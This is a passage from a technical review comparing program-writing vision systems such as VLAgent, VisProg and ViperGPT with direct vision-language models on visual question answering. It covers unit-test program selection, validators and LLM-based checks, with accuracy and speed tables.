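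The accuracy gains are less impressive than they first appear. Choosing programs by unit tests raised accuracy by 11.4 points over writing a single program, averaged over three datasets and two language models, but the researchers counted every crash as a wrong answer. The supplement also gives results where a direct model answers whenever the program crashes, and the table shows both sets of results for GQA.

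| How the system chose the program | CodeLlama, crash counts as wrong | CodeLlama, direct model after a crash | CodeGemma, crash counts as wrong | CodeGemma, direct model after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no choice | 36.0% | 44.8% | 41.8% | 44.8% |
| Most common answer of five programs | 42.5% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 46.6% |
| Best of five by unit tests | 49.3% | 49.3% | 48.0% | 48.1% |

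When the system can fall back on a direct model, the average gain over the three datasets shrinks from 11.4 points to 1.8, so most of the original gain came from avoiding programs that crash. On Winoground, the program must decide whether a caption matches a picture, and half the pairs match. The chosen programs scored 50% and 52%, no better than guessing.

The tests are often wrong. Three people checked 300 of them and found that the picture matched the expected answer in 75%. The most common fault was a missing object. If a perfect program failed every faulty test and the faults were independent, it would pass all five tests only 24% of the time. When the system uses the tests to reject programs, Panagopoulou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, which requires four passes out of five. Under the same assumptions, it would reject a perfect program 37% of the time.

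Rejecting a program can be useful even when its answer is right. The researchers inspected 40 CodeLlama programs that answered matching questions correctly but that the tests would reject, and judged 65% of them to be unreliable from the start.

The test scores can also replace right answers as the reward for training the language model that writes the programs. Rewarding right answers also reinforces programs that reach them by luck. Training on test scores instead raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, even though it used no correct answers. Each round of training took about 90 minutes instead of 30, because every program had to run on the made-up pictures.

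### Checks on the code and on each step

Other checks take less work but catch fewer kinds of mistake. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write code that tests the type, format and meaning of an answer. For instance, the answer to a question about colour should be a colour. This raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points, to 46.1%. These tests would not catch the program that compared a girl with herself, because "yes" is an acceptable kind of answer.

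*VIRO* (2026) uses a language model to write programs that locate the object a phrase describes. The model can use only a fixed set of operations, each with a built-in check that makes a wrong candidate less likely to pass to the next step. In free-form Python, the model would have to write such checks itself and might leave them out. Before a program runs, a validator checks for faults, such as a rank that isn't a positive whole number, and sends faulty programs back for correction. The validator checks only form, so a well-formed program with the wrong logic can pass.

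Checking a program's logic requires understanding the question. In *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), a language model judges whether a program covers the objects and relations in the question, and a vision-language model judges the detector's boxes. Both judgments serve as training signals. One faulty program, for a question about a shelf below a sink, left out the word "below" and used the sink's width where it needed the height. This method can find mistakes that *VIRO*'s validator would let through, but the program is both written and judged by language models, which may misread a question in the same way.

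Another option is to describe the picture in code that a computer can run. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) discusses VCode, a system that writes drawing code from a picture, which can then be turned back into an image. A missing object or a wrong count shows up in the drawing, whereas a written answer with the same error looks just like a correct one.

Some repairs make the program's steps less informative. VLAgent has a second model write a caption and compares it with the program's answer. If the caption contains explicit evidence against that answer, VLAgent gives the answer derived from the caption instead. In one example, a caption that mentioned "a grassy field" changed the answer from "no" to "yes". The new answer was right, but the program's steps no longer explained it. The second network in the 2015 module network caused the same problem.

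Modules tested beforehand have to be tested again if they are trained further. The probabilistic method that corrected the popsicle error, for example, adjusts the outputs of pre-trained models by training through the whole program, so earlier test results no longer describe those models exactly.

### Programs or direct answers?

A vision-language model can also answer directly from the picture and the question. Xu and colleagues compared both approaches on four benchmarks. These include VQAv2, the second version of VQA, and MME questions about whether an object exists, where it is and what colour it is.

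| System | NLVR2 | GQA | VQAv2 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answers** | | | | |
| BLIP | 44.8% | 54.5% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| InternVL3 | 50.6% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 51.2% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 85.7% |
| Phi-3.5 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| **Programs** | | | | |
| ViperGPT | not given | 35.5% | 37.4% | 58.1% |
| VisProg | 69.3% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 85.3% |
| VLAgent | 74.1% | 61.9% | 76.9% | 88.4% |

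VLAgent is clearly better than the two 2023 systems, but how it compares with direct models depends on the benchmark. Phi-3.5 beats it by almost 11 points on GQA, and BLIP, which was trained on VQAv2, beats it on that benchmark. VLAgent's advantage on NLVR2 should be read with caution, because three of the direct models scored 45–51% on true-or-false questions about pairs of photographs, which is no better than guessing. In the 2020 faithfulness test, an older network without modules had reached 71.7% after training on NLVR2.

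BLIP is also one of the models that VLAgent's question-answering module can call, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of what the program adds. Without its checks, VLAgent scored 54.4% on GQA when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, about the same as BLIP alone. On VQAv2 it scored 72.3%, nine points below BLIP. On NLVR2 it scored 69.3%, almost 25 points above BLIP, because the program queries each photograph separately and combines the answers in code. Breaking up a question seems to help when a model can't handle the whole question directly, but may reduce accuracy when it can.

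The programs are also slower than asking BLIP directly. VLAgent took 3.24 seconds per GQA question without its checks, while one call to BLIP, its question-answering module, took 0.17 seconds. BLIP alone should therefore take roughly a twentieth of the time, for the same accuracy. The checks raised accuracy on GQA from 54.4% to 61.9%, but they also raised the time per question to 7.54 seconds, or 5.10 when some parts ran at the same time. The caption check accounted for most of the extra time.

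On NeXT-QA, a set of questions about videos, VLAgent scored 74.1% and the best direct model 72.2%. With 1,493 questions, this difference could be due to chance. VLAgent had a clearer advantage in locating a person from a long description. Its box overlapped the correct one by more than 90% in 63.2% of cases, compared with 56.2% for the best direct model. At 50% overlap, the direct model was slightly ahead, with 84.1% against 82.6%. Specialised detectors draw precise boxes, and a program can use them without retraining anything.

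These comparisons mostly involve small direct models. GPT-5 appears only in a few examples that Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate their system's strengths, so the results don't show how programs compare with the strongest models of 2025 or 2026.

Direct models make most sense for everyday questions that one model can answer as a whole. They are faster and don't lose information between steps. Programs make more sense when the answer depends on exact counting or comparison, when precise locations matter, or when someone has to check how the system reached its answer. The two can also be combined. When Panagopoulou and colleagues passed questions to BLIP-2 whenever a program failed its unit tests, accuracy on GQA was about 54%, compared with 45% when they did so only after a program crashed, though BLIP-2's answers came without any steps to inspect.
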